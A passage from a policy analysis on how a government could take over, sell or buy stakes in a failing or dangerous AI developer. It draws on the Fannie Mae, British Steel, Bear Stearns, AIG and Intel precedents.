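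The boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both consented to conservatorship. James Lockhart, FHFA's director, told the Senate in *The Appointment of FHFA as Conservator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2008) that he had presented his assessment to each company with Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and Treasury secretary Henry Paulson. The law made consent easier by protecting directors who agreed in good faith from lawsuits by shareholders and creditors. A company that refused could ask a judge to remove the conservator, but only after the takeover, and within 30 days of it.

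As conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, FHFA had the combined powers of the companies' owners and managers, and could sell assets without anyone's approval. The *Statement of FHFA Director James B. Lockhart* (2008) named two new chief executives, stopped dividends on the existing shares and ended all lobbying. Shareholders kept their shares but lost their say in how the companies were run.

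These powers did not cover the companies' losses, so the Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, which it could draw in any quarter when it owed more than its assets were worth. In return the Treasury received senior preferred shares, which ranked ahead of all other shares, and warrants to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares for a nominal price. The preferred shares started with a $1 billion claim on each company, which grew by the amount the company drew. The company owed a 10% yearly dividend on the total. In May 2009 the Treasury raised the limit to $200 billion each, and that December it suspended the limit until the end of 2012.

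### The profit sweep and the Supreme Court

When the two companies earned too little to cover the Treasury's 10% dividend, they drew more Treasury money to pay it, which raised the next dividend. A company that had drawn $100 billion and earned nothing would owe a $10 billion dividend, draw another $10 billion to pay it, and owe $11 billion the next year. By mid-2012 the two companies had drawn more than $187 billion and had used $26 billion of it to pay the Treasury's dividends.

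In August 2012 FHFA and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with a quarterly payment of almost all of each company's net worth (its assets minus what it owes). If a company could keep a reserve of $3 billion, it paid $7 billion when its net worth at the end of a quarter was $10 billion, and nothing when it was $2 billion. The companies then became very profitable, and from 2013 to 2016 they paid the Treasury about $200 billion, at least $124 billion more than they would have paid under the old terms.

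Shareholders sued, arguing that a conservator had no power to give away nearly everything the companies earned. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because of two provisions in the 2008 statute. One provision barred judges from restraining a conservator that stayed within its powers. The other let FHFA act in the best interests of the company "or the Agency". Justice Samuel Alito wrote that FHFA could therefore put people who relied on a stable mortgage market ahead of the shareholders.

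The shareholders won a separate argument, that Congress could not protect FHFA's single director from dismissal by the president. But the court refused to undo the sweep on that ground, and left lower courts to decide whether the director's protection had caused the shareholders any loss.

Similar wording in an AI law would let a conservator withdraw a profitable but dangerous model without first proving that shareholders would benefit. It would also let a government take the profits of a company it controlled. Alito acknowledged that the sweep made it impossible for the companies to leave conservatorship, because they could not build up capital or repay the Treasury. The Treasury and FHFA suspended the cash payments in January 2021. Lockhart had said in 2008 that FHFA would run the companies until they were stable, and it was still running them when the court ruled almost 13 years later.

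### Why it worked in a weekend

The takeover relied on the new housing law, which Lockhart had been requesting since he became Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator, and on years of supervision. FHFA's predecessor had overseen both companies under a 1992 law. It held Fannie Mae to a formal order from 2006 to 2008, and in April 2008 it rated both companies a significant concern. That summer, credit examiners from the Fed and another bank regulator checked the housing regulator's analysis.

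No federal agency has comparable files on an AI developer. A conservator would need at least the facts that an AI living will would list. An examiner who had worked inside the company for two years might know most of these facts, but an official who arrived with a court order would have to ask the people whose powers the government had just taken.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had a fairly simple business: they bought mortgages, turned them into securities and guaranteed the payments. The sums were enormous, but officials could judge the business by house prices, missed payments and the money left to absorb losses. Providing an AI model is also routine once it is running, but an AI developer's research is much harder for an outsider to direct.

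Most of the staff at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could carry on as before. FHFA director James Lockhart asked the departing chief executives to help with the handover, made few other management changes and set up programmes to retain employees. FHFA examiners were in the offices from the first morning to reassure people and, in his words, "dispel rumors". The collapse of the mortgage market probably also helped to keep staff, since few rivals would have been hiring. Skilled AI engineers would have much better alternatives if their employer were placed in conservatorship.

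Lockhart also told the Senate that the Treasury's money was critical to making the arrangement work. An AI conservator might need less public money, since customers' payments could support the service. But it would inherit the company's long-term computing contracts, so the law would have to let it cancel them, as the receiver of a failed bank can.

### Taking over a nuclear plant

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows a takeover even when a company is financially healthy. Under section 186, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a plant's licence if the owner made false statements in the application or broke the rules, and can then immediately take back the plant's enriched uranium or plutonium.

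Normally the commission must first give the owner notice and a chance to correct the problem. If it finds the case is of extreme importance to national defence or to public health and safety, it can skip those steps and immediately take the material or enter and operate the plant.

Section 188 protects customers by letting the commission take possession of a plant that has lost its licence if the public still needs its electricity. The commission can run the plant until that need ends or a new licence takes effect. Under both sections, the government must pay just compensation for using the plant. The commission does not appear to have operated a commercial plant under either section.

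An AI law could divide the powers in the same way, with one letting officials secure the weights and another letting them keep the service running for customers. The new licence would also give the takeover an end point, which the housing law lacked. But section 186 depends on the breach of a licence, and AI developers do not yet need one.

Ownership differs too. In 1954 the government owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium that companies used, so Congress wrote the law in terms of taking the material back. Developers own their model weights, so a law that let officials take the weights would raise the question of whether the government must pay the developers.

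### Britain's one-day steel law

British ministers used their new powers on British Steel as soon as Parliament granted them. Jingye, the Chinese group that had owned British Steel since 2020, said the company was losing £700,000 a day. In March 2025 Jingye rejected a government offer of £500 million towards cleaner furnaces and announced plans to close the UK's last two working blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe in northern England.

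According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026), officials advised ministers on 28 March 2025 that there was "no affordable solution" for keeping steelmaking at Scunthorpe, and officials had no budget or legal power to intervene. Three days later they learned of cancelled and diverted orders for raw materials. A blast furnace that cools is costly and difficult to restart. Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed a law the same day.

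Under the UK's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, a minister can order a steel company to keep using named equipment if it might otherwise fall out of use and the minister considers its use to be in the public interest. If the company disobeys, or there is a risk that it will, the minister can do anything the company could do to keep the equipment running. That includes hiring staff, signing contracts, appointing managers and entering the site by force. Anyone on the site must give reasonable help when asked, and refusing without a good excuse is punishable by up to two years in prison. The act has no expiry date, and it protects people who follow the minister's directions from being sued for doing so.

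Jingye remained the owner, but officials barred its representatives from the site and from the company's accounts. Civil servants and consultants arrived on the day the act passed, and British Steel had an interim chief executive two days later. On 25 April the works was one day from falling below its minimum stock of iron ore pellets. Supplies then recovered and the furnaces kept running.

The rescue had cost £377 million by the end of January 2026, or about £1.3 million a day. That was nearly twice the daily loss Jingye had reported, although some of the money paid for raw materials and advisers. The department had no fixed spending limit or repayment schedule, and production missed its target almost every week. The National Audit Office concluded that the department had intervened "without a clear exit strategy".

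Public ownership eventually replaced government control. Talks with Jingye about a long-term rescue failed, and by May 2026 the government had provided £484 million to keep the business going, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* became law on 15 July, and the government took ownership the next day, 15 months after it had taken control.

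An independent valuer will decide whether to compensate Jingye. The government planned to publish the rules in the autumn (SteelOrbis, *UK government nationalizes British Steel to safeguard domestic steelmaking*). The business minister, Peter Kyle, said that Jingye might receive nothing (NDTV, *UK Nationalises British Steel, Takes Control From China's Jingye*). Jingye has demanded full compensation and begun consultations under an investment treaty, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*, 2026). Britain, which avoided buying the company in 2025, may still have to pay for it.

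Passing the law in a day also left no time to improve it. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* notes that the text did not change between introduction and enactment, and criticises the minister's power to issue directions without parliamentary scrutiny. Ministers did promise to update Parliament every four weeks, according to Hansard's *British Steel* (2025).

The act's wording would suit only some AI emergencies. It lets ministers give directions only to secure the "continued and safe use" of equipment. A similar AI law could keep a useful service running after its owner decided to close it, but would give ministers no clear power to permanently retire a dangerous model.

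### What an AI conservatorship law would have to state

Congress could combine parts of these laws. The table is a rough sketch, and the time limits are only suggestions.

| Part of the law | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Grounds | The board consents, the developer cannot pay for an essential service or for guarding its weights, it breaks a final safety order, or it hides models from inspectors |
| Powers | Everything the directors, officers and shareholders could do, plus control of every copy of the weights and the right to stop training, withdraw models and cancel contracts |
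| Limits | No political changes to the model's answers, and no use of customers' conversations except to run or protect the service |
| Court review | The developer can challenge the takeover within 30 days, while the conservator stays in charge |
| Duration | Six months, which a judge can extend to two years; after that, only Congress can extend it |
| Exit | Return to the owners, sale, or receivership, under a plan published within 90 days |

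The grounds for conservatorship would have to be ones an official could prove quickly, such as a missed payment or a refusal to admit inspectors. Breach of a safety order would also be fairly easy to prove, but only if Congress had already given an agency the power to issue such orders. Grounds based on conduct could apply to a solvent developer, just as regulators can already place a solvent bank in conservatorship.

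The housing law directs a conservator to "preserve and conserve" the company's property. A court might read that phrase as forbidding the conservator to delete a dangerous model, since the model's weights could be the company's most valuable asset. An AI law should instead state explicitly that the conservator may restrict or destroy a model for public safety, and should require a second agency to approve any destruction.

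Limits on a conservator's powers matter more for an AI developer than they did for a mortgage company. A conservator with all of the company's powers could read millions of private conversations or change how a model answered questions about an election. Under *Collins*, the president could dismiss the head of an agency like FHFA at will, so the law could not rely on that person's independence. It could instead have outside auditors check changes to the model and report to Congress, and let users sue if officials misused their data.

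A conservator could repay public loans from the company's profits but should leave the rest in the company, since taking all the profits would again make it impossible for the company to leave conservatorship. The law should set a spending limit, which the British department lacked, and require the conservator to ask Congress before exceeding it.

A deadline would force officials to choose an exit. It could weaken their position in a sale, though, because buyers would know when officials had to sell. Letting a judge extend the takeover would reduce that problem. Owners who wanted the company back would have to show that they had fixed the original fault, for example by passing a security inspection or raising enough money to pay for computers. If they could not, officials would have to find a buyer or move the company into receivership.

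### Could a conservator run the company without its staff?

The most serious objection is that a conservator would have the company's legal powers but not the knowledge needed to use them. OpenAI's board ran into this problem in November 2023, when it used its clear authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. A government could not expect more loyalty from employees than the company's own directors received.

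The two rescues above are weak evidence against this objection. Fannie Mae's employees had few other places to go. At Scunthorpe, the government stepped in to keep open furnaces that the owner wanted to close, so about 4,000 workers had good reason to cooperate with officials. An AI developer's staff might see a conservator as the threat to their work, especially if the government had stepped in because of the company's conduct.

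A conservator could not force engineers to stay. The British act requires people on the site to help, but does not stop them from resigning. In the US, the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, so Congress could punish theft or sabotage but could not make engineers keep working.

How many of the developer's staff a conservator needs depends on what it is trying to do. Shutting down a model takes few people, because a conservator with the company's legal powers could tell the cloud companies to lock out departing staff or turn off the machines. Guarding the weights takes more people, but outside security engineers could do much of that work. Keeping an existing service running would take some of the developer's own engineers, because outsiders would not know how to fix its faults. Training a better model would take most of the research team.

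Like the custodian of the closed unit, the conservator could pay essential employees to stay. Paying 500 people $2 million each for six months would cost $1 billion, about five days of Anthropic's computing bills. Money would not persuade everyone, so it would also help to keep respected technical managers and replace only the people responsible for the original problem. Regulators could make developers document how their systems work and train a backup team before any takeover, so that each resignation would do less damage.

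These measures might keep a service and its safeguards working for several months, but they probably would not make a developer viable again if its best researchers had left. The company would lose value each month as its models aged. Conservatorship would therefore work better as a short transition to a new owner than as a long rehabilitation like the one FHFA attempted, and officials should start looking for a buyer in the first week.

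## Could a stronger company be made to take over a failing developer?

No US law lets officials order one company to buy another, and none did in 2008. Officials arranged mergers then by setting deadlines, taking on losses that buyers feared, relaxing rules and pressuring boards.

### Bear Stearns

On Friday 14 March 2008 the New York Fed lent Bear Stearns $12.9 billion through JPMorgan to get it through the day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC*. The Fed had authorised the loan for up to 28 days. But the Yale case study *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity* says that officials told Bear's chief executive that evening to find a buyer before markets opened on Monday. JPMorgan was the only viable bidder, and Bear's board accepted its offer of $2 a share.

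The Federal Reserve's *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act* explains that the Fed's loan against the mortgage assets JPMorgan did not want was non-recourse, meaning the Fed could collect only from those assets and not from JPMorgan.

Bear's employees owned about a third of the company, and they and other shareholders objected to the price. A week later JPMorgan raised its offer to $10 a share and agreed to take the first $1 billion of losses on the assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bear Stearns*. The Fed would take any losses beyond that. JPMorgan also bought 95 million new shares. Together with the directors' votes, these gave it nearly 45% of the total, as The New York Sun's *Fed Is Faulted For Sweetening The Deal* reported, so the other shareholders had little chance of stopping the sale.

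### Wachovia

Depositors withdrew about $5.7 billion from Wachovia, the fourth-largest US banking group, on Friday 26 September. The bank told its regulator that it could not pay its creditors on Monday without a rescue. Citigroup and Wells Fargo both considered buying it, and by Sunday both wanted the government to share the losses. Steel (2010), Wachovia's chief executive, testified that FDIC chairman Sheila Bair told him by phone that neither purchase could go ahead without public help.

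The FDIC chose Citigroup to buy Wachovia's banking business. Citigroup would bear up to $42 billion of losses on a $312 billion pool of loans, and the FDIC would cover any further losses in return for $12 billion of preferred shares and warrants. But the two banks ran out of time to sign a full contract.

On 30 September 2008 the tax authorities made it easier for a buyer to deduct an acquired bank's losses. Two days later Wells Fargo offered about $7 a share for Wachovia, against Citigroup's $1, and asked for no FDIC money. According to the FDIC's *Use of Systemic Risk Exceptions for Individual Institutions during the Financial Crisis*, the Treasury's inspector general found that the tax change was meant to encourage strong banks to buy weak ones, but found no basis for saying that officials had timed it to help a particular deal. The Fed approved the merger nine days after the banks announced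 it.

The FDIC chose Citigroup to save Wachovia, and eight weeks later Citigroup needed its own rescue. If the merger had gone through, officials would have had to support both banks at once.

### Lehman

Treasury secretary Henry Paulson told the heads of the big Wall Street firms on Friday 12 September that the government would contribute "not a penny" to a rescue of Lehman. Lehman's lawyer thought this was a bluff to make the firms pay. A New York Fed plan from two days earlier supports his view. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, the plan recommended that officials settle on a maximum loan and not reveal it. By Saturday night the British bank Barclays was ready to buy Lehman, and the other firms had agreed to finance the assets Barclays did not want.

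The deal then failed over who would guarantee Lehman's trades until the sale was complete. The New York Fed wanted Barclays to do it, as JPMorgan had done for Bear, but under British rules Barclays first needed a shareholder vote, which would have taken weeks. The British regulator refused to waive the vote and asked the New York Fed to give the guarantee instead, but Paulson would not allow it. Alistair Darling, Britain's finance minister, later said that he had vetoed the deal because British taxpayers would in effect have been underwriting an American bank.

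Paulson had pressed Darling the week before to relax the shareholder rules, according to Channel 4 News' *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers*. The regulator, however, said it first heard about the guarantee on Saturday night. Officials who want a foreign buyer for an AI developer should therefore settle such approvals before the final weekend.

Barclays did better by waiting until Lehman went bankrupt. It then bought the businesses it wanted for $250 million and paid more than $1 billion for a New York office tower and two data centres, according to CNN Money's *Lehman throws in the keys* (2008).

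### Pressure on boards

Bank of America agreed to buy the securities firm Merrill Lynch on the weekend that Lehman failed. In December it considered withdrawing because Merrill's losses were growing. Paulson warned its chief executive, Ken Lewis, that the Fed could remove him and the board if the bank backed out. The bank completed the purchase on 1 January 2009, and two weeks later the government announced an aid package for it that included $20 billion of capital.

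The threat was credible because the Fed supervised Bank of America. No agency supervises Google or Amazon in that way, but a government can still press a technology company's board informally. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive eleven days after he resigned. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report by The Information that the president dialled into the board meeting. But it is much easier to persuade a board to bring back a popular chief executive than to take on another company's debts.

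### What would persuade a buyer?

Bear's deadline was the opening of the markets, but an AI developer's would more likely be the due date of a computing bill it could not pay. Officials could set an earlier deadline by offering a short loan and refusing to renew it. But a tight deadline would leave little time to inspect the models, and the buyer might discover a serious security fault only after the takeover.

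The buyer would probably worry most about the developer's computing contracts. Suppose the buyer expected to lose between $20 billion and $70 billion on capacity it did not need. A government could promise to cover any loss above $30 billion, which would cost it nothing at the low end and $40 billion at the high end. The Fed can no longer make a loan designed for one company, so Congress would probably have to provide the money.

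A buyer could also wait until the developer filed for bankruptcy and could cancel those contracts, then bid only for the models and customers. A guarantee would have to be generous enough to make buying early more attractive than waiting. The public would then pay to spare customers a disruption and to save the cloud companies from losses.

### Who could buy a developer?

Few companies could afford Anthropic at its recent value of more than $1 trillion, but a failing developer would be much cheaper. A buyer could also pay in its own shares, as SpaceX did when it bought Cursor, a coding assistant, for $60 billion.

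| Possible buyer | What it would bring | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Chips that already run Claude, and its own AI researchers | It sells a rival model |
| Amazon or Microsoft | Data centres and business customers | It sells computing to other developers |
| Nvidia or Broadcom | Chips and engineers | It would compete with its own customers |
| OpenAI or Meta | Staff who can train frontier models | One fewer independent developer |
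| A sovereign wealth fund | Money | Foreign-investment review, and no staff to run the models |

Google and Amazon have an advantage as buyers because Anthropic has committed much of its future spending to them. If Google bought Anthropic, the contract under which Anthropic owes it at least $111.1 billion would become an internal payment. Google would still take on about $790 billion of Anthropic's commitments to others unless it could renegotiate them.

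A developer's failure might weaken its strongest potential buyers just as officials needed them. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other technology companies planned to put $26 billion into Anthropic at its listing, according to COINTURK's *Anthropic'e 26 milyar dolarlık yatırım planı*, citing CNBC. If Anthropic failed, they would lose money on their shares and, in several cases, a large customer.

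### Competition law

US companies must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of most mergers worth more than about $134 million, then wait 30 days, or 15 if the seller is bankrupt. The agencies can end the wait early or ask for more documents, which often adds months. To stop a merger, they must persuade a judge that it may substantially lessen competition. The notice requirement doesn't cover transfers from a federal agency, so a sale by a government receiver might not need the wait.

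In their 2023 guidelines, the agencies measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. They presume a merger is harmful if it leaves the total above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic has 55% of enterprise spending and OpenAI has 31%, and those two shares alone give a total of 3,986. If OpenAI bought Anthropic, the total would rise by 3,410. Even a buyer with a 1% share would raise it by 110, so almost any company that sells a competing model would face the presumption. A judge might define the market more broadly, which would lower these figures.

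The failing-firm defence, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1930, can save such a merger. Under the guidelines the company must meet three conditions:

- It probably cannot pay its debts in the near future.
- It could not reorganise successfully in bankruptcy.
- It has tried in good faith to find a buyer that would do less harm to competition, and has failed.

An AI developer might not meet the bankruptcy condition, because it could cancel its computing contracts in bankruptcy and keep selling a profitable service. It could also fail the condition on searching for another buyer, because the guidelines count any offer above the assets' liquidation value as a reasonable alternative. Suppose a developer's assets would fetch $5 billion if it closed, and a rival offers $40 billion for the company while an investment fund offers $6 billion. The fund's bid would count, so the rival could not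 use the defence, even if the fund had nobody who could run the models. A dangerous developer with plenty of cash could not use the defence either.

In 2008 Lloyds TSB wanted to buy HBOS, a failing mortgage lender, but the UK competition authority warned that the merger could harm customers. British ministers made financial stability a legal ground for approving mergers and let the purchase proceed. Lloyds then needed about £20 billion of public money. US officials have no such override. Federal agencies can decide not to sue, but state attorneys general could still bring a case.

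### Foreign investors

Sovereign funds already own shares in AI developers. Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi's MGX in OpenAI. The foreign-investment committee can review a foreign bid at a bankruptcy auction. It can also review a minority stake in a company with sensitive technology or large stores of personal data if the investor would get a board seat or private technical information. An investor largely owned by a foreign government must notify the committee at least 30 days before taking a quarter or more of the votes in such a company.

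A fund that took a small stake and no board seat might avoid review and provide cash quickly, but somebody else would have to run the company. If a foreign investor wanted control, the committee could attach security conditions to its approval, such as keeping the weights in the United States and letting only approved staff handle them. No agency has a similar general power to impose conditions on an American buyer.

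### How fast the sector is consolidating

Private mergers can move quickly when the buyer is willing. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with the social network X in 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor in April and used it in June (Associated Press, *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, 2026). According to Gold's *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny* (2026), a merger between SpaceX and Tesla, the carmaker Musk runs, could face antitrust scrutiny.

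The xAI merger is the closest of these to a rescue. After taking on xAI's debt, SpaceX reported a net loss of $4.94 billion for 2025, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. But Musk controlled both companies, so he did not have to persuade a reluctant board.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a website that hosts millions of openly available AI models, is taking longer. The companies announced the $12.93 billion deal in September 2026 and expect to complete it in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a main channel for distributing AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. A developer that could not pay next month's computing bill would need a loan to wait that long.

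### Hiring the staff instead

A buyer can avoid much of this delay by licensing a company's technology and hiring its best people. The old company continues to exist and keeps its customers and debts. Google paid $2.7 billion for such a deal with the chatbot maker Character.AI in 2024. In December 2025 Nvidia made a similar $20 billion deal with the chip designer Groq and hired its chief executive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*.

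Regulators can still investigate these deals. Britain's competition authority treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, as a merger, though it cleared the deal in September 2024. The US Justice Department has examined the Groq deal, as Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reported.

A deal like this for a failing frontier developer could leave the public worse off. The engineers would have new jobs within days, but the old company would still hold the model weights and serve hospitals, with few people left to do either safely. If the old company went bankrupt within two years, a trustee could sue the buyer for paying too little, but the staff would already be gone. Officials who had lent the developer money could require the buyer to leave enough engineers behind for six months.

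### Would the buyer be any safer?

A rival developer could solve the staffing problem that a conservator would face. It would have engineers who understood frontier models, and the failed company's staff might rather work for it than for a government official. In 2023 most of OpenAI's employees were ready to move to Microsoft. Paying employees to stay would also help. Nvidia has set aside up to about $1 billion in shares to keep Hugging Face's employees, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*.

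A technically skilled buyer may still be careless. Engadget's *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* recounts that xAI's chatbot, Grok, made antisemitic statements in 2025 and that xAI later let users generate sexualised images of women and children. All 11 of Musk's co-founders at xAI have left. Selling a careful developer to a company with that record could weaken the safeguards on the developer's models. A government could attach conditions to any guarantee, such as requiring the buyer to keep the filters and security team for two years and admit inspectors, but it would have little leverage over a buyer that needed no public money.

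Mergers can also move a problem into a larger company. Most of Wachovia's worst loans came from a lender it had bought earlier. The four largest US banks held 11.2% of the industry's assets in late 1984 and 39.5% in late 2007, and the crisis mergers then made several of them even bigger. An AI developer that absorbed a failed rival would have more customers to protect and more computing contracts to pay for, and fewer companies could rescue it.

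Officials could reduce this problem by selling copies of the same model to two or three buyers, who could each serve some of the failed company's customers. Each extra copy would give thieves another target, so this would suit models already on general sale, while the most dangerous weights stayed in the closed unit. The buyers would also have to compete for the engineers or agree to share them.

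## What control would a government get by buying shares?

If no company would take over a failing developer, a government could put money into it in exchange for shares. The government's control would depend on the terms. In September 2008 the US government took almost 80% of AIG and replaced the chief executive. A month later it started putting money into hundreds of banks, but got very little say in how they did business.

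### AIG

AIG was about to run out of cash on Tuesday 16 September 2008. Banks led by Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan had tried to arrange a private loan and given up. The New York Fed then offered to lend up to $85 billion for two years on much the same terms. The interest rate was 8.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to each other. AIG also had to pay 8.5% a year on any part of the $85 billion it did not borrow, so it would have owed about $7.2 billion a year even if it had borrowed nothing.

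AIG also had to pledge most of its assets and give the government a 79.9% stake, just below the 80% at which different accounting rules would have applied. The directors had a few hours to choose between these terms and bankruptcy, and they accepted the loan. Paulson insisted on a new chief executive, so Edward Liddy, a former head of the insurer Allstate, replaced Robert Willumstad. The government did not yet own any shares, but it could remove Willumstad because AIG needed the loan.

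The government's stake in AIG consisted of preferred shares that, unusually, carried 79.9% of the votes. In January 2009 the New York Fed set up a trust with three independent trustees to hold the shares for the Treasury's benefit, so that the Fed would not be both AIG's lender and its controlling shareholder. The trustees helped choose several new directors that year.

Even with 79.9% of the votes, the government could not cancel AIG's contracts. In March 2009 the company paid about $165 million in bonuses to staff of the unit whose trades had nearly ruined it. Liddy said he disliked the payments but had to make them because AIG had promised them before the rescue. An AI developer's computing contracts would also bind a new majority owner, whereas a bankrupt company or a receiver could cancel them.

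The government took more than four years to exit AIG. The company raised money by selling businesses, including two large life insurers abroad, and repaid the Fed in January 2011. The government then swapped its preferred shares for ordinary ones, which gave the Treasury 92% of the company. The Treasury sold these shares in stages until December 2012. The government made about $22.7 billion on the rescue. An AI developer would find it harder to repay a loan this way, because it has one main business and could not sell part of it as easily as AIG sold an insurer.

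### Starr v. United States

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for tens of billions of dollars. It argued that the Fed could lend to AIG but had no power to demand ownership in return. In June 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims agreed, finding that Section 13(3) let the Fed charge interest but not take a borrower's shares. He awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would probably have received nothing.

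An appeals court threw out the finding of illegality in 2017, holding that any right to sue over the stake belonged to AIG, whose board had decided in 2013 not to sue. No higher court has decided whether the Fed could lawfully take the shares.

The case suggests that shareholders of a company on the edge of bankruptcy will struggle to prove that a rescue cost them anything. Shareholders of a healthy developer could easily prove a loss, because if a government took 79.9% of a company worth $1.25 trillion and paid nothing, they would lose about $1 trillion.

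### The bank programme

The Treasury had clearer authority to invest in banks, because the law that created TARP allowed it to buy shares and required it to take warrants as well. It invested about $205 billion in 707 banks through the main scheme, the Capital Purchase Program. Nine of the largest took part after Paulson called their chief executives to a meeting on 13 October 2008, where officials made clear that they could not realistically refuse.

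The terms were mild. For each $10 billion it received, a bank paid a dividend of $500 million a year, rising to $900 million after five years, and gave the Treasury warrants to buy $1.5 billion of ordinary shares. As usual with preferred shares, the Treasury had no vote on everyday business, and it could not tell a bank whom to lend to. A bank needed the Treasury's permission to raise its ordinary dividend during the first three years, and the Treasury could appoint two directors if the bank missed six quarterly dividends.

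Officials wanted it that way because they aimed to restore confidence, and healthy banks might have resisted anything that looked like nationalisation. Several of the largest banks repaid the money in 2009, partly to escape new limits on executive pay. The Treasury recovered more than it had invested, but its conditions lasted only as long as a bank kept the money. A developer that recovered quickly could escape a government's safety conditions in the same way, unless it had agreed that they would outlast the investment.

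### What a controlling stake would cost

When a company sells new shares, the buyer's stake depends on how much it pays and what the company was worth beforehand. If the company was worth V and the government puts in G, the company is worth V + G afterwards and the government owns G/(V + G). If a company worth $100 billion receives $25 billion, it is then worth $125 billion and the government owns 20%.

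The government must therefore put in V × s/(1 − s) to own a share s. For 79.9%, that is V × 0.799/0.201, or about four times what the company was worth before the investment. The table shows the cost for a developer at three valuations.

| Stake | Developer worth $1.25 trillion | Worth $200 billion | Worth $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $66 billion | $10.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 50% | $1.25 trillion | $200 billion | $20 billion |
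| 79.9% | $5 trillion | $795 billion | $80 billion |

Five trillion dollars is close to what the federal government collects in taxes in a year. Buying 79.9% of the existing shares from their owners would cost less, about $1 trillion, but none of that money would go to the company. These figures assume that every share carries one vote, which is not true at every developer.

The government got its stake in AIG for far less than this arithmetic suggests. AIG's shares were worth about $10 billion in total on the day of the rescue, so a 79.9% stake in new shares would have cost about $40 billion. The trust paid $500,000, because AIG handed over the stake as a condition of the loan. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion needed $36 billion to cover six months of computing bills. If the Treasury bought $36 billion of new shares, it would own 64% of the company and might never get the money back.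 If it lent the money on the terms AIG got, it could demand 79.9% and still expect repayment if the company recovered.

A government can therefore afford control only after a developer's value has collapsed, when there may be much less to control. AIG's insurance subsidiaries were still sound after its shares had lost more than 90% of their value in 2008. A developer whose value had fallen from $1.25 trillion to $20 billion would probably have lost many of its customers and researchers, or be selling an outdated model. Waiting for a low price would also leave the model weights with a company that was running out of money.

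A government could get around this by agreeing on the stake early and letting it take effect later. If it was already giving a developer something valuable, such as a loan guarantee for a data centre, it could ask for a warrant in return, to be used only if the developer failed a security inspection or missed a payment for computing. The US government already holds a conditional warrant for shares in the chip maker Intel.

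### Intel, MP Materials and US Steel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grant money Intel was already due to receive. Most of the money came from the CHIPS Act of 2022, which pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. According to CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal*, the government also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share, but can use it only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. The warrant discourages Intel from selling the factories.

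The US government's stake in Intel gives it almost no control. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) quotes Intel's statement, which describes "passive ownership" with no board seat and no right to inside information. The government must vote with Intel's board on most matters. In exchange for the shares, it gave up its power to withhold grants if Intel did not build the factories it had promised. A letter to the Commerce Department on the Senate Banking Committee's website quotes Intel's filing, under which Intel's CHIPS Act obligations count as discharged as far as the law permits.

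The deal has done well as an investment. The stake was worth as much as $61 billion before a sell-off cut it to about $41 billion, according to *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* (Mint, from the Wall Street Journal). President Trump told Fortune that he "should have asked for more" of the company (Malay Mail, 2026).

In a 2025 deal, the Defense Department got $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, which mines and processes rare-earth metals for magnets. The department can convert these into ordinary shares, and it also got a ten-year warrant. Together they could amount to about 15% of the company, according to UA.News' *Trump considers US government acquisition of stake in chipmaker Nvidia*. The department also guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's output for ten years, which probably gives it more influence over MP than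 its shares do.

At US Steel, by contrast, the government got control but no claim on profits. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the government approved the takeover on condition that it received a golden share. This share lets the president appoint one director, and the company needs the president's consent to move its headquarters or production abroad, cut promised investment or close certain plants early. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its Granite City plant in Illinois after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned that the president would use the share.

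### The legal basis for these stakes

Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that the administration has taken its stakes with the companies' formal consent, although some may have felt they had no choice. The administration has not published a detailed legal justification. For Intel it spent money that Congress had set aside for chip factories, and for US Steel it used its power to block foreign takeovers.

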